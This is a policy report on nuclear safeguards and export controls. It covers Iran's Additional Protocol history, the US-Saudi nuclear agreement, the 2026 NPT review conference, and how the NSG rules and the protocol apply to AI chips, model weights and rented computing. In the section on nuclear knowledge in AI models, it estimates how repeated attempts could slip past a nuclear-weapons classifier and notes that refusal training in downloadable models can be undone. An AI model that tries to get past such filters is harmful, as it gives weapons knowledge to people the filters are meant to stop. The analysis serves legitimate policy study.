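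The board had grounds to find Iran non-compliant in November 2003, but it criticised Iran's "breaches" and avoided the word "non-compliance" to give the European negotiations a chance. It made the finding in September 2005, after Iran had resumed uranium conversion, and decided on 4 February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran stopped applying the protocol two days later.

Inspectors could still measure uranium at Natanz, but they could no longer visit the workshops that made centrifuges, so they did not know how many centrifuges Iran had or whether some had gone elsewhere. In September 2009 Iran told the agency about a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, shortly before the United States, Britain and France exposed it. Inspectors might not have found the plant even with the Additional Protocol in force, but it would have let them ask to visit once they had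 a lead.

The Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions in Resolution 1737 of December 2006. It also required Iran to give the IAEA the access the agency needed to resolve its questions, but only called on Iran to ratify the Additional Protocol. The Council could have gone further under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures, but Russia and China were reluctant and either could have vetoed a stronger text.

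### The 2015 deal and the halt of February 2021

In 2015 Iran agreed with six major powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It began applying its protocol again on 16 January 2016, this time provisionally under Article 17, so the commitment had a clearer legal basis than in 2003. Iran also promised to seek ratification by October 2023. Inspectors regained complementary access, and the deal also let them monitor the production of rotors and uranium concentrate.

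The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which ended its earlier sanctions and created an enforcement procedure known as snapback. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the earlier resolutions would take effect again unless the Council voted within thirty days to keep the sanctions lifted. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing further relief, and Russia and China could not block this with their own vetoes.

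The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. After a leading Iranian nuclear scientist was assassinated in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering the government to stop applying the protocol unless Iran got relief from sanctions. The government stopped on 23 February 2021.

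Inspectors lost the wider declarations and short-notice visits for a second time. Cameras in the centrifuge workshops continued to run for a while, but Iran kept the recordings. In June 2022 Iran removed the agency's equipment. After that, the agency could no longer establish how many centrifuges Iran had made. Under the comprehensive agreement, it still counted the enriched uranium at declared plants, including uranium enriched to 60 percent.

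Iran's protocol had never entered into force, so the board had a weaker legal case against the halt than it would have had if Japan had done the same. Western governments could accuse Iran of breaking the 2015 deal, but Iran could answer that the United States had broken it first. The board therefore relied on Iran's older safeguards agreement and on the undeclared uranium at Turquzabad and other places. In November 2024 it asked Grossi for a "comprehensive and updated assessment", as the IAEA recalled in its report the following spring. The board also wanted the assessment to cover whether the agency could still verify that Iran had not diverted any material.

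On 12 June 2025, the board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in almost twenty years. The board could now refer Iran to the Security Council again, and Britain, France and Germany could still trigger snapback.

### After the strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left.

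This time inspectors lost sight of the nuclear material itself, which they had kept checking through both earlier halts. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the war began. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency's planning figure for one bomb is 25 kilograms of that isotope, so the stockpile would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month.

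Inspectors have also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told the agency about in June 2025. They were due to visit on the day the strikes began. More than a year later, the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

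Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement on resuming inspections on 9 September, but the old UN resolutions still returned later that month, ending the sanctions relief. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board said the resolutions were back in effect. Iran, Russia and China reject the procedure as invalid, so enforcing the sanctions depends partly on governments that don't recognise them.

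Access improved briefly. Grossi said on 19 November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). They had not reached the bombed plants or verified the enriched uranium. The next day the board called on Iran to account for both without delay, and Iran responded by declaring the September agreement void.

A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nuclear facilities were again among the targets (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). By November, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power reactor in the latest quarter (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

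Iran told the IAEA that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. It said it would resume its obligations when "legal and actual conditions" allowed. Iran also worries about confidentiality, because the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. If inspectors reported where the uranium was and the report leaked, an enemy could use it to choose targets.

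That fear is understandable, but it doesn't release Iran from its safeguards agreement, which has no clause for suspending inspections after an attack. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board on 19 November that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. The agency has suggested gradual steps.

The IAEA's board has few legal options left. It can demand a special inspection or report Iran to the Security Council again. The Council can order access, but Russia or China could veto any new measure, and snapback has already restored the earlier UN sanctions. A harsher response could push Iran to leave the NPT, which would end even its legal duty to admit inspectors to Bushehr.

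If the protocol were in force, inspectors would have clearer rights to look for the missing uranium and the Isfahan plant. Iran probably still wouldn't let them in, because it is already refusing access that a binding agreement requires. The protocol was most useful from 2016 to 2021, when Iran was cooperating and inspectors could gradually learn about its nuclear industry. Each halt made that knowledge less reliable, and inspectors will have to reconstruct years of missing records if they return.

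### The Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia wants nuclear power and its own uranium enrichment, and its leaders have said they would build a bomb if Iran did. Its talks with the United States on nuclear cooperation stalled for more than a decade because it would not accept an Additional Protocol or give up enrichment. The Trump administration dropped both demands, and the two governments signed an agreement in July 2026.

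In a 2020 defence act, the US Congress restricted nuclear cooperation agreements with countries that have no Additional Protocol, but let the president proceed after sending it a report justifying the choice. The Trump administration sent the report for Saudi Arabia in November 2025 and submitted the agreement itself on 24 August 2026, according to *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026). The agreement takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress blocks it. In early December, *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Arab Gulf States Institute, 2026) described it as likely to come into force that month.

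Trump has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The deal's text does not include that condition. It also does not require an Additional Protocol, so Trump has given up that concession on inspections.

In place of a protocol, the two countries negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out if its board approves. It borrows a good deal from the protocol. Saudi Arabia would describe the buildings at sites covered by the cooperation, report related manufacturing and submit ten-year plans. Inspectors could take environmental samples and visit these sites on the same short notice as under a protocol.

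But these rights apply only at the covered sites. If Saudi Arabia mined and milled uranium without American help, the bilateral agreement would not require it to declare the work. If a visit to a covered site left a question unanswered, the two governments would consult the IAEA about what to do next. Inspectors would lack the main thing a protocol would add, an automatic right to go to undeclared places.

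The US government's assessment mentions press reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah, and Saudi Arabia declined to comment on them. There is no evidence that the kingdom has broken its NPT obligations. Under an Additional Protocol, the IAEA could ask to take samples at the site and might settle the matter within days.

The agreement begins with a two-year joint study and does not yet transfer enrichment technology. After the study, the two governments could agree to enrich uranium to 5 percent and, following another study, to as much as 20 percent. The United States would not share centrifuge designs. According to press reports, one option is an American-run plant that Saudi staff could not enter. The same reports say that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study's conclusion was against the American plant.

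The suppliers' guidelines make a protocol a condition for selling enrichment technology, so an American transfer to Saudi Arabia would test that rule. The administration might rely on the alternative for states that are carrying out "appropriate safeguards agreements" while a protocol is pending. The bilateral agreement arguably qualifies as such an agreement, but Saudi Arabia has not promised a protocol, so it is hard to see how one could be pending. The kingdom may also fail the separate condition on export controls, since it lacks comprehensive rules, according to the American assessment. The Arms Control Association found that the unclassified assessment does not discuss how the deal fits the guidelines.

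Supporters of the deal argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply Saudi Arabia under fewer safeguards. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, replies that neither country has sold Saudi Arabia enrichment technology and that the same guidelines apply to both. It adds that Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for the life of a reactor. This is a fair account of the past, but China's reactor sales to Pakistan show that a supplier can stretch the rules when it wants a contract. An American exception would make it easier for suppliers to defend doing so.

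Other buyers will notice too. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States and brought an Additional Protocol into force the next year. The agreement lets it seek terms as favourable as any the United States later gives another non-nuclear-weapon state in the region. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) warns that more states may now reject the protocol in negotiations with American or other suppliers.

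Saudi Arabia already had little reason to accept an Additional Protocol if it wanted only reactors. Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies had bid to build its first two, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines would have allowed any of these companies to supply them without a protocol.

### The 2026 review conference

NPT parties had a chance to strengthen the case for the protocol when they met in New York in April and May 2026. The European Union said the "current IAEA verification standard" under Article III of the treaty was a comprehensive agreement together with a protocol. The Non-Aligned Movement and the Arab Group said the standard was the comprehensive agreement alone.

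The wording matters because, if the parties came to treat the protocol as part of the safeguards that Article III requires, Brazil and Egypt would find it harder to call their refusal a free choice. The Non-Aligned Movement also asked suppliers not to restrict nuclear trade with any NPT party that has a comprehensive safeguards agreement. On that view, suppliers should not require a protocol even when selling an enrichment plant.

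The conference settled none of this and ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The main obstacle was a sentence in the final draft saying that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear facilities.

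The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, never put the draft to a decision. The parties' last agreed position on the protocol therefore dates from 2010, when they encouraged every state to bring one into force but left the choice to each government. They will hold their next review conference in 2031.

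## Whether the present nuclear rules reach AI chips, software and models

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) guidelines and the Additional Protocol already apply to a few uses of AI, because the guidelines cover knowledge as well as goods and the protocol covers some research done entirely on a computer. They do not cover most of the trade in AI chips and models. For some exports, whether the rules apply depends on how a government reads definitions that predate the technology.

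### How the guidelines control knowledge

The Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines control "technology", which they define as "specific information required" for the development, production or use of an item on one of the two lists. This covers details such as the wall thickness of a particular centrifuge rotor, but a textbook on rotating machinery is too general to count. "Development" means everything before production, including design research, design concepts and prototype testing.

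Technology includes technical assistance as well as technical data, so an engineer who explains over the phone how to balance a rotor is transferring technology, even without sending a file.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. Part 1 covers software especially designed or prepared for developing, producing or using anything on the Trigger List. Part 2 covers only the software described in its annex, such as programs that turn ordinary electronics into a control unit for a machine tool.

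A small difference in how Parts 1 and 2 define "use" could matter for AI. Part 1 defines it as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "or" refurbishing, while Part 2 uses "and" instead of "or". The US Department of Commerce reads the "and" literally, so information about a dual-use machine counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six activities. On that reading, a chatbot could explain to a foreign customer how to operate a listed furnace without transferring "use" technology, as long as it did not also cover all five of the other activities.

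The public-domain exemption covers information available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright does not count as a restriction. The exemption for basic scientific research covers work done mainly to understand fundamental principles rather than to reach a practical goal. Part 2 also exempts software that shops sell from stock without restriction and that buyers can install without much help.

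Officials call a transfer that involves no physical object an "intangible transfer". Such a transfer can be made by email, which customs officers do not see. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2018) points to less obvious channels, including academic journals, training manuals and foreign takeovers of companies. It also found that cloud computing raises difficult questions about whether, how and when the controls apply.

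In July 2025 the Nuclear Suppliers Group endorsed a paper on intangible transfers, which its *Good Practices* page describes as an overview of practical measures for limiting unlicensed transfers of sensitive technology. The paper concerns technology the group already controls. It may help a government supervise how a centrifuge company shares its files, but it does not add AI models to either of the group's control lists.

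### Five test exports

The table applies the guidelines to five exports. The reasons follow it.

| Export | Do the guidelines apply? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips for a commercial data centre | No | Neither list includes them |
| The same chips for a weapons laboratory | Yes, the exporter needs a licence | The catch-all rule |
| A general model with freely published weights | No | The definition of technology and the public-domain exemption |
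| A model trained on controlled enrichment data | Probably | An untested reading of "specific information required" or of "software" |
| Remote use of a foreign data centre | Probably not, if the customer rents only computing time | An untested reading of "transfer" |

AI chips are not on the Trigger List because nobody designs them especially for reactors or enrichment plants, and the dual-use list has no entry for computers or processors. A cloud company can therefore buy 10,000 chips without a nuclear licence, although it may need a different licence under national rules on AI chips. A government could use its discretion under paragraph 8 of Part 2 to apply the nuclear guidelines to chips, but other supplier governments would not have to do the same.

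Chips sold to a weapons laboratory can need a licence, because the catch-all rule requires one for chips intended even partly for research on a nuclear explosive device. The rule would also cover an order from a university if the exporter knew that the university ran warhead simulations for the army.

The catch-all rule requires a licensing officer to review the order but does not determine whether the officer should approve it. The instruction to refuse, in paragraph 2, applies to listed items, and mainly to their use in non-nuclear-weapon states. A government therefore has more freedom to approve chips for a weapons laboratory in Russia or China than the term "catch-all" suggests.

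Negotiators argued about that limit when they drafted the dual-use rules. *Pages 5-11 from FCO 177/694* (2023), an archive's description of a British diplomatic record, reports a controversy in January 1992 over deleting the words "non-nuclear weapons state", which raised concerns about discrimination. The British defence ministry worried that other members might apply the guidelines to exports to nuclear-weapon states, which could have made it harder to buy goods for Britain's weapons programme, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025).

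American supercomputer exports are a precedent for the weapons-laboratory case. In October 1996 the Clinton administration refused to let Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories buy American supercomputers, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. Government experts feared that Russia would use them to improve its warheads without testing. But a year earlier the administration had relaxed its export controls so much that the number of individual supercomputer licences fell by almost 90 percent. In *Senate Hearing 105-871*, Senator Thad Cochran said that the Russian and Chinese weapons complexes had obtained American machines after the change.

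American law already had a rule much like the catch-all. Exporters needed a licence for any item they knew, or had reason to know, was for nuclear weapons work. IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 to selling computers to one of the Russian laboratories and was fined $8.5 million. The rule allowed prosecutors to punish the company, but only after the laboratory had the computers. An AI chip subject only to the catch-all could reach a weapons laboratory in the same way.

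It is less clear how much the chips would help. A later report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that the executive branch considered such computers important for designing or improving "advanced nuclear explosives". A first bomb needs much less computing. American scientists designed the bombs of 1945 with desk calculators and punched-card machines. Refusing to sell chips would therefore do more to slow a state that wants smaller or more powerful warheads than one trying to build its first bomb.

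### Why computers are not on the dual-use list

The suppliers considered listing computers. When their working group met at Annapolis, Maryland, in October 1991, the draft dual-use list had an entry for them. According to *Pages 36-39 from FCO 177-103* (2023), another archive description, Britain proposed discussing that entry separately, in a forum for certain types of computer, and other delegations agreed. By January 1992 the group had agreed on 65 items. The description of its meeting that month mentions specific discussions of machine tools, carbon fibre and nickel powder, but not of computers.

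Neither description explains why the suppliers left computers out, but one likely reason is the volume of ordinary trade in them. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994) counted about 55,000 American licences for nuclear-related dual-use exports to 36 countries of concern between 1985 and 1992. Roughly 47,000 of these, or 86 percent, were for computers. Officials rarely licensed maraging steel, which has few uses outside the nuclear industry.

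Most of the computer sales were probably harmless, but GAO found some worrying buyers when it looked more closely at eight countries, including Iraq, Pakistan and India. Of the 24,048 licences approved for these countries between 1988 and 1992, 1,508 were for organisations known or suspected to be involved in developing nuclear explosives or making fissile material. Many of these licences were for computers. GAO found no evidence that the exports had helped a weapons programme, but it also found that checks after delivery were weak. Embassy staff who inspected the goods usually lacked the technical knowledge to recognise a diversion.

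The suppliers may also have thought that other arrangements were enough. CoCom, through which the United States and its allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, still covered advanced computers in 1992 and did not disband until 1994. The United States and Japan, then the main makers of supercomputers, also coordinated their sales.

A computer entry would also have gone out of date quickly. In the late 1990s, GAO was assessing the foreign availability of machines that could perform more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. Today's phones are hundreds of times faster. If the suppliers had listed computers at that threshold and never raised it, the entry would now cover nearly every phone and laptop. The list's other thresholds, such as centrifuge rotor diameter, have stayed useful for decades because the physics of enrichment does not change.

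### A general model that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can copy and run them. A general model of this kind is trained on a great deal of published physics and can explain how a centrifuge works, but it is not "specific information required" for a listed item and was not especially designed for nuclear work. The guidelines would not cover it even if the developer kept the weights private and sold them to a foreign company for office work.

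Publishing a model can also bring it under the public-domain exemption, although not every "open" model clearly qualifies. Many open-model licences forbid certain uses, such as weapons development. Such terms do not necessarily restrict dissemination, but a licence that limits who may pass on copies could. Whether the exemption applies makes no difference for a general model, because the definition of technology already excludes it.

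The exemption might not cover weights that contained controlled information. It applies to information already made available, and the guidelines do not explain what happens when publishing is itself the transfer. If a company trained a model on secret rotor drawings and posted the weights online, its government could prosecute it under secrecy or export law. But anyone abroad could already have copied the file, and the company could not withdraw those copies.

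The catch-all rule is of little use for published models because a developer who posts a file publicly does not know who will download it.

### A model trained on centrifuge data

Suppose a European centrifuge company trains a model on its own rotor drawings, test records and failure reports so that its engineers can ask it for design advice. The company then wants to send the model's weights to another company abroad.

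The case for requiring a licence is that the weights could provide the same information as the drawings. If the foreign company can ask the AI model for a rotor's dimensions and get the right answer, it has received information it needs to build the rotor. The guidelines cover technical data in any form, including data on disks and tapes. They list "models" among those forms, although the drafters presumably meant engineering models.

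The argument against treating model weights as controlled technology rests on the words "specific" and "required". The weights mix the controlled information with everything else the model has learned. Nobody can identify which numbers store a particular dimension of a component, and the model may sometimes give the wrong one. On a strict reading, the weights are not technology, although an answer that contains the correct dimension is.

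A licensing officer could partly settle this by experiment. The company could ask the model questions whose answers appear only in its confidential records, and ask the same questions of a similar model that never saw those records. If only the company's model answers correctly, its weights must contain the controlled information. A poor score would be less conclusive, because the recipient might extract more with better questions or further training.

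A simpler argument relies on the definition of software. The weights alone are not a sequence of instructions, but together with the program that runs them they form a design tool, which the company made especially for developing centrifuges. The officer then only has to establish what the tool is for, which is easier than establishing what the weights contain. Together, the two readings make it likely that the company needs a licence, although a court could reject both.

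If the guidelines apply, so do their strict conditions for enrichment technology. The company could share the model with a partner in a joint enrichment venture but could not properly sell it to an ordinary customer. American developers would also have to consider Part 810, the Department of Energy's controls on nuclear technology.

The answer is much less certain for a model trained only on published papers. Each paper is in the public domain, but the model might combine them into a workable design that nobody has published. An engineer who sent that design abroad would be transferring technology. But it is hard to argue that the developer had already transferred it by exporting the weights, before anyone had asked for the design.

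### Renting computers in another country

A customer who rents AI chips in a foreign data centre sends in data and receives results, while the chips stay where they are. The guidelines control the "transfer" of equipment, materials, software and technology but do not define the word. In ordinary usage, renting computing time is a service and transfers none of these things.

The catch-all rule has the same limit because it requires a licence to transfer unlisted "items". A weapons laboratory that could not get a licence to import chips might therefore be able to rent the same chips abroad. A government could argue that exclusive remote control of a machine amounts to a transfer, but this would stretch the text further than treating a centrifuge model as technology.

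The case is stronger if the data centre's staff help the laboratory set up its simulation. But the guidelines control technical assistance only as a form of technology for a listed item, so advice on running a warhead simulation might still fall outside them. National law can go further. British exporters need a licence for technical assistance meant for weapons of mass destruction, according to the UK government's *export of technology remote access and the use of cloud computing services*. They may even need one to transfer technology within Britain if it is meant for use in such weapons abroad.

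Controlled information can also travel in the opposite direction, for example when a reactor company uploads its drawings to a foreign server. Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to exporters no 1159* requires a permit only if there is a reasonable possibility of disclosure. A foreign government's legal power to demand the data does not alone create that possibility. The company should also consider how well the provider protects the data and whether anyone could challenge such a demand. If the protection is strong enough, the company does not need a permit.

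That approach works well for storage, because the company can encrypt the drawings and keep the key at home. It works less well for AI training, since the chips normally have to decrypt the data to use it. The data's owner then depends on the security of the chips and the honesty of whoever runs the data centre.

### Nuclear weapons knowledge in AI models

If a user abroad asks a chatbot how to make a centrifuge rotor and the answer includes controlled details, the developer may have transferred technology without any employee seeing the answer. No licensing office could review millions of conversations a day, so preventing such transfers depends in practice on how developers test and filter their models.

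Governments keep the most important facts about nuclear weapon design secret, so a developer without access to them cannot tell whether a model's detailed answer about a warhead is correct. OpenAI acknowledged in safety reports published in late 2024 and early 2025 that it had tested its models' nuclear knowledge only with unclassified information, which limited what it could conclude.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads, can tell whether an AI model has dangerous nuclear knowledge. Anthropic began working with the agency in 2024 so that government specialists could test its Claude models for such knowledge. The detailed results are not public because a list of correct answers would be useful to a weapon designer.

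Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it and the NNSA had built their filter as a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that did not reveal secrets, and Anthropic used it to generate artificial conversations for developing and testing the classifier. In these tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the conversations about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96 percent.

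Those are good results for a first version, but a persistent user could still get past the classifier. It misses 5.2 percent of worrying conversations, or about one in nineteen. If each attempt had the same independent chance of being missed, a user who tried ten times would have a 41 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.948¹⁰). The developer can reduce that chance by suspending the account after the first alert.

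A classifier that raises no false alarms in testing may still raise some in use. If it flags none of 100 harmless test conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Anthropic found that real conversations were harder to classify than artificial ones. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, its classifier flagged some users who were only discussing the news.

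A filter of this kind works only when the developer runs the model on its own computers. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the filter. For published models, the developer has to remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and users can often undo the refusal training.

Because fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, the most valuable nuclear knowledge in a model may concern manufacturing rather than warhead design. A model that could diagnose a wobbling centrifuge rotor would replace some of the help that Iraq bought from German specialists. A filter that looked only for questions about bombs could easily miss a conversation about rotor vibration.

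### AI research under the Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol does not mention AI, but the IAEA's guidelines on declaring research already include computer simulation. Using AI instead of conventional software should therefore not change whether a state has to declare a project.

If a government laboratory trains a neural network to design better centrifuge rotors, the state must declare the project, giving its location and a general description. The state does not have to hand over the weights or the training data, so inspectors would learn that the project exists but not how good its designs are.

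The reporting duty is weaker for private research without state involvement. A government must still try to report a company's use of AI to improve an enrichment process, but a start-up's AI-assisted reactor design could go undeclared.

Research on improved maintenance is exempt, so a state would not have to declare an AI system that predicts when a reactor's pumps will fail. It also would not have to declare a general AI model just because some users ask it about enrichment, since the model's developer is not carrying out those users' research. The state might still have to declare a user's own project.

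A government cannot avoid declaring a centrifuge project by running its simulations on remote computers abroad. It is less clear whether the declared location should be the engineers' office, the data centre or both. The office would probably be more useful to inspectors, because they would find the people and records there.

A data centre could appear in a state's declaration because of its location. Technology companies want to place data centres beside nuclear power stations to secure electricity, and a state must describe every building within the declared boundary of a nuclear site. Inspectors could enter a data centre inside that boundary to check for undeclared nuclear material, but they would have no right to find out what its chips were computing.

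Under the Additional Protocol, a state does not have to report exports of AI chips, software or model weights, even if the customer is designing an enrichment plant, because Annex II does not list them.

### What it would take to change the rules

Paragraph 18 of Part 1 requires unanimous consent for any change, and Part 2 also changes only by consensus, so Russia or China could block an entry on AI chips. China would have a reason to do so, since American controls already restrict its access to these chips.

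Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could raise AI without creating a new procedure, because the group's technical experts can already advise on emerging technologies "applicable to nuclear activities", according to the history circulated by the IAEA. The Australia Group, a similar body that coordinates controls related to chemical and biological weapons, has already discussed the proliferation risks of AI, according to *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

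An entry on AI chips would be hard to justify under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own standard that dual-use entries should cover only "significant" and "controllable" goods. Chips could help a state improve its warheads, but they are not essential for a first bomb, and nearly all of them go to customers with no connection to nuclear weapons. The entry would also have to serve the group's purpose of preventing nuclear proliferation and nuclear terrorism. The group could not use it to address cyberattacks, biological weapons or the loss of control over AI systems without changing that purpose.

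A narrower amendment would be more realistic. Members could add a note that "technology" includes controlled information that a user can recover from a trained model, and that "software" includes the weights a program needs to run. This would settle the case of the centrifuge company without affecting ordinary models. Members have changed their software rules before, in an amendment published by the IAEA that exempted the software needed to install, operate, maintain or repair equipment exported under a licence. But that amendment removed a burden, and it is usually harder to get agreement on adding one, as this note would.

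A government could also act alone and try to persuade the others later. Stewart describes how Britain learned as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be buying inverters, which the dual-use list now calls frequency changers. Inverters had many ordinary uses, and a British trade official worried that controls would affect non-nuclear trade. Britain decided to control their export anyway in 1978, and approached other countries that made or could make them. The group did not adopt a common dual-use list until 1992, and a similar fourteen-year delay would make any control on a particular generation of AI chips pointless.

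In principle, the Additional Protocol is easier to change, because the IAEA's board can amend its two annexes under Article 16. But those annexes cover only industrial activities, equipment and non-nuclear material. The board might be able to add a particular kind of computer to Annex II if it could show a connection with nuclear work. It could not add model weights, which are neither equipment nor material, or require states to declare large AI training runs. Those changes would require rewriting the protocol's main articles and renegotiating them with each of the 144 states that have a protocol in force.

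The IAEA's Statute, the treaty that created the agency, also limits the safeguards it can apply at a state's request to that state's activities "in the field of atomic energy". That field includes research on an enrichment plant, even if an AI system does most of it, but not training a chatbot. The agency therefore could not take on general inspections of AI computing under its present mandate, even if a government invited it to.

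Member states could amend the Statute. Two-thirds of those voting at the General Conference would have to approve the change, and two-thirds of all members would then have to accept it through their own legal procedures. In 1999 the conference approved an amendment to enlarge the agency's board, but 25 years later too few members had accepted it for it to take effect.

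## A suppliers' group for AI chips and models

The nuclear guidelines leave out most AI exports and would be hard to amend, so some writers on AI policy have proposed a new suppliers' group that would apply the Nuclear Suppliers Group's methods to AI chips and models. No such group exists, but governments have tried versions of most of its proposed parts since October 2022, when the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

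One set of rules would not suit everything a suppliers' group might control. Chips have to be physically shipped. The most advanced chipmaking machines are the size of a bus, and their makers have to keep servicing them. A model's weights are a file, and a customer who rents computing abroad receives no goods. The table shows how each part of the nuclear system could be adapted to each case.

| Part of the nuclear system | Chips | Chipmaking machines | Model weights | Rented computing |
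|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control list | Speed of the chip | Type and precision of the machine | Computing used in training, or tested abilities | Amount of computing per customer |
| Conditions of supply | Reports on where the chips are | A named factory and product | Protection against theft | Checks on who the customer is |
| Retransfer consent | For resale or a move abroad | For resale | For passing on copies or altered versions | For subletting |
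| Catch-all rule | Slower chips for a forbidden use | Spare parts and repairs | Smaller models for a forbidden use | Small rentals for a forbidden use |
| Denial notices | Useful against front companies | Very useful, since buyers are few | Useless once a copy is out | Useful if cloud companies see them |
| Essential members | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | Netherlands, Japan, United States | United States, China | Every country with large data centres |

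The catch-all row is the hardest to fill in. The nuclear rule works because members agree that they want to prevent work on nuclear explosives. Governments have no comparable agreement about AI. Training a large model is legal almost everywhere, and the same model may help one user write software and another attack a power grid.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The closest thing to an AI suppliers' group is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 governments coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods, including computers and chips. In 1996 it replaced CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War export-control group. Members decide by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block any change. China is not a member, nor is Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

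Wassenaar members also tell one another about refusals but, unlike nuclear suppliers, don't have to consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. A member that approves such a sale has up to 60 days to tell the others, and by then the chips could be running in a data centre.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still agree on some changes. The EU control list that took effect in November 2026 includes Wassenaar decisions from 2025. The Brussels Times reported that the update added some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the patterned masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most precise way of printing circuits. But the update also contains "additional commitments" that EU members accepted within the arrangement. The British government's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) similarly separates changes agreed in the 2025 reviews from controls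 on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing that stem from Britain's "wider international commitments". The government expected both to take effect in early December.

Willing governments now adopt in parallel the controls that the full membership cannot agree on. Western officials mainly blame Russia for the blockage. The EU numbers such items separately, in a "500" series that, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, includes quantum computers and equipment for lithography and etching.

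A government that acts outside the consensus needs a power in its own law to do so. Many export laws cover items on internationally agreed lists, plus unlisted items for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Chips that a Chinese company wants for a commercial chatbot fit neither category. An EU country can require a licence for an unlisted item on grounds of public security, and other EU countries can then apply the same control. In 2023, the Netherlands used its national powers to require export licences for advanced lithography machines, and Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its own control list. Taiwan has required licences for sales to the Chinese chip companies Huawei and SMIC since June 2025.

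A new group would have to find a way to include Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state. The World Trade Organization admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". A suppliers' group could do the same, though probably not if it also wanted China as a member.

### Chips: from worldwide caps to five risky countries

A control list for chips needs a measure of speed. American rules use "total processing performance", or TPP, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

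In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which came closer than any other measure to the conditions in Part 1 of the nuclear guidelines. It let eighteen close allies buy chips freely and continued to shut out countries under an American arms embargo, including China. It would have capped most other countries at 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Data centre companies could obtain much larger allowances if they met security standards and reported on their chips, and small orders needed no licence.

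The nuclear guidelines have no such cap, so a supplier may sell a qualified buyer as many reactors as it wants. The chip rule limited quantities because a thousand AI chips and a hundred thousand pose very different risks, even if the buyer is the same.

The rule also failed partly because it was the work of one government. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that industry and American allies protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. News agencies reported in March 2026 that the Commerce Department had drafted another worldwide licensing system, with light checks on small orders and commitments from the buyer's government for the largest ones. The department withdrew that draft the same month.

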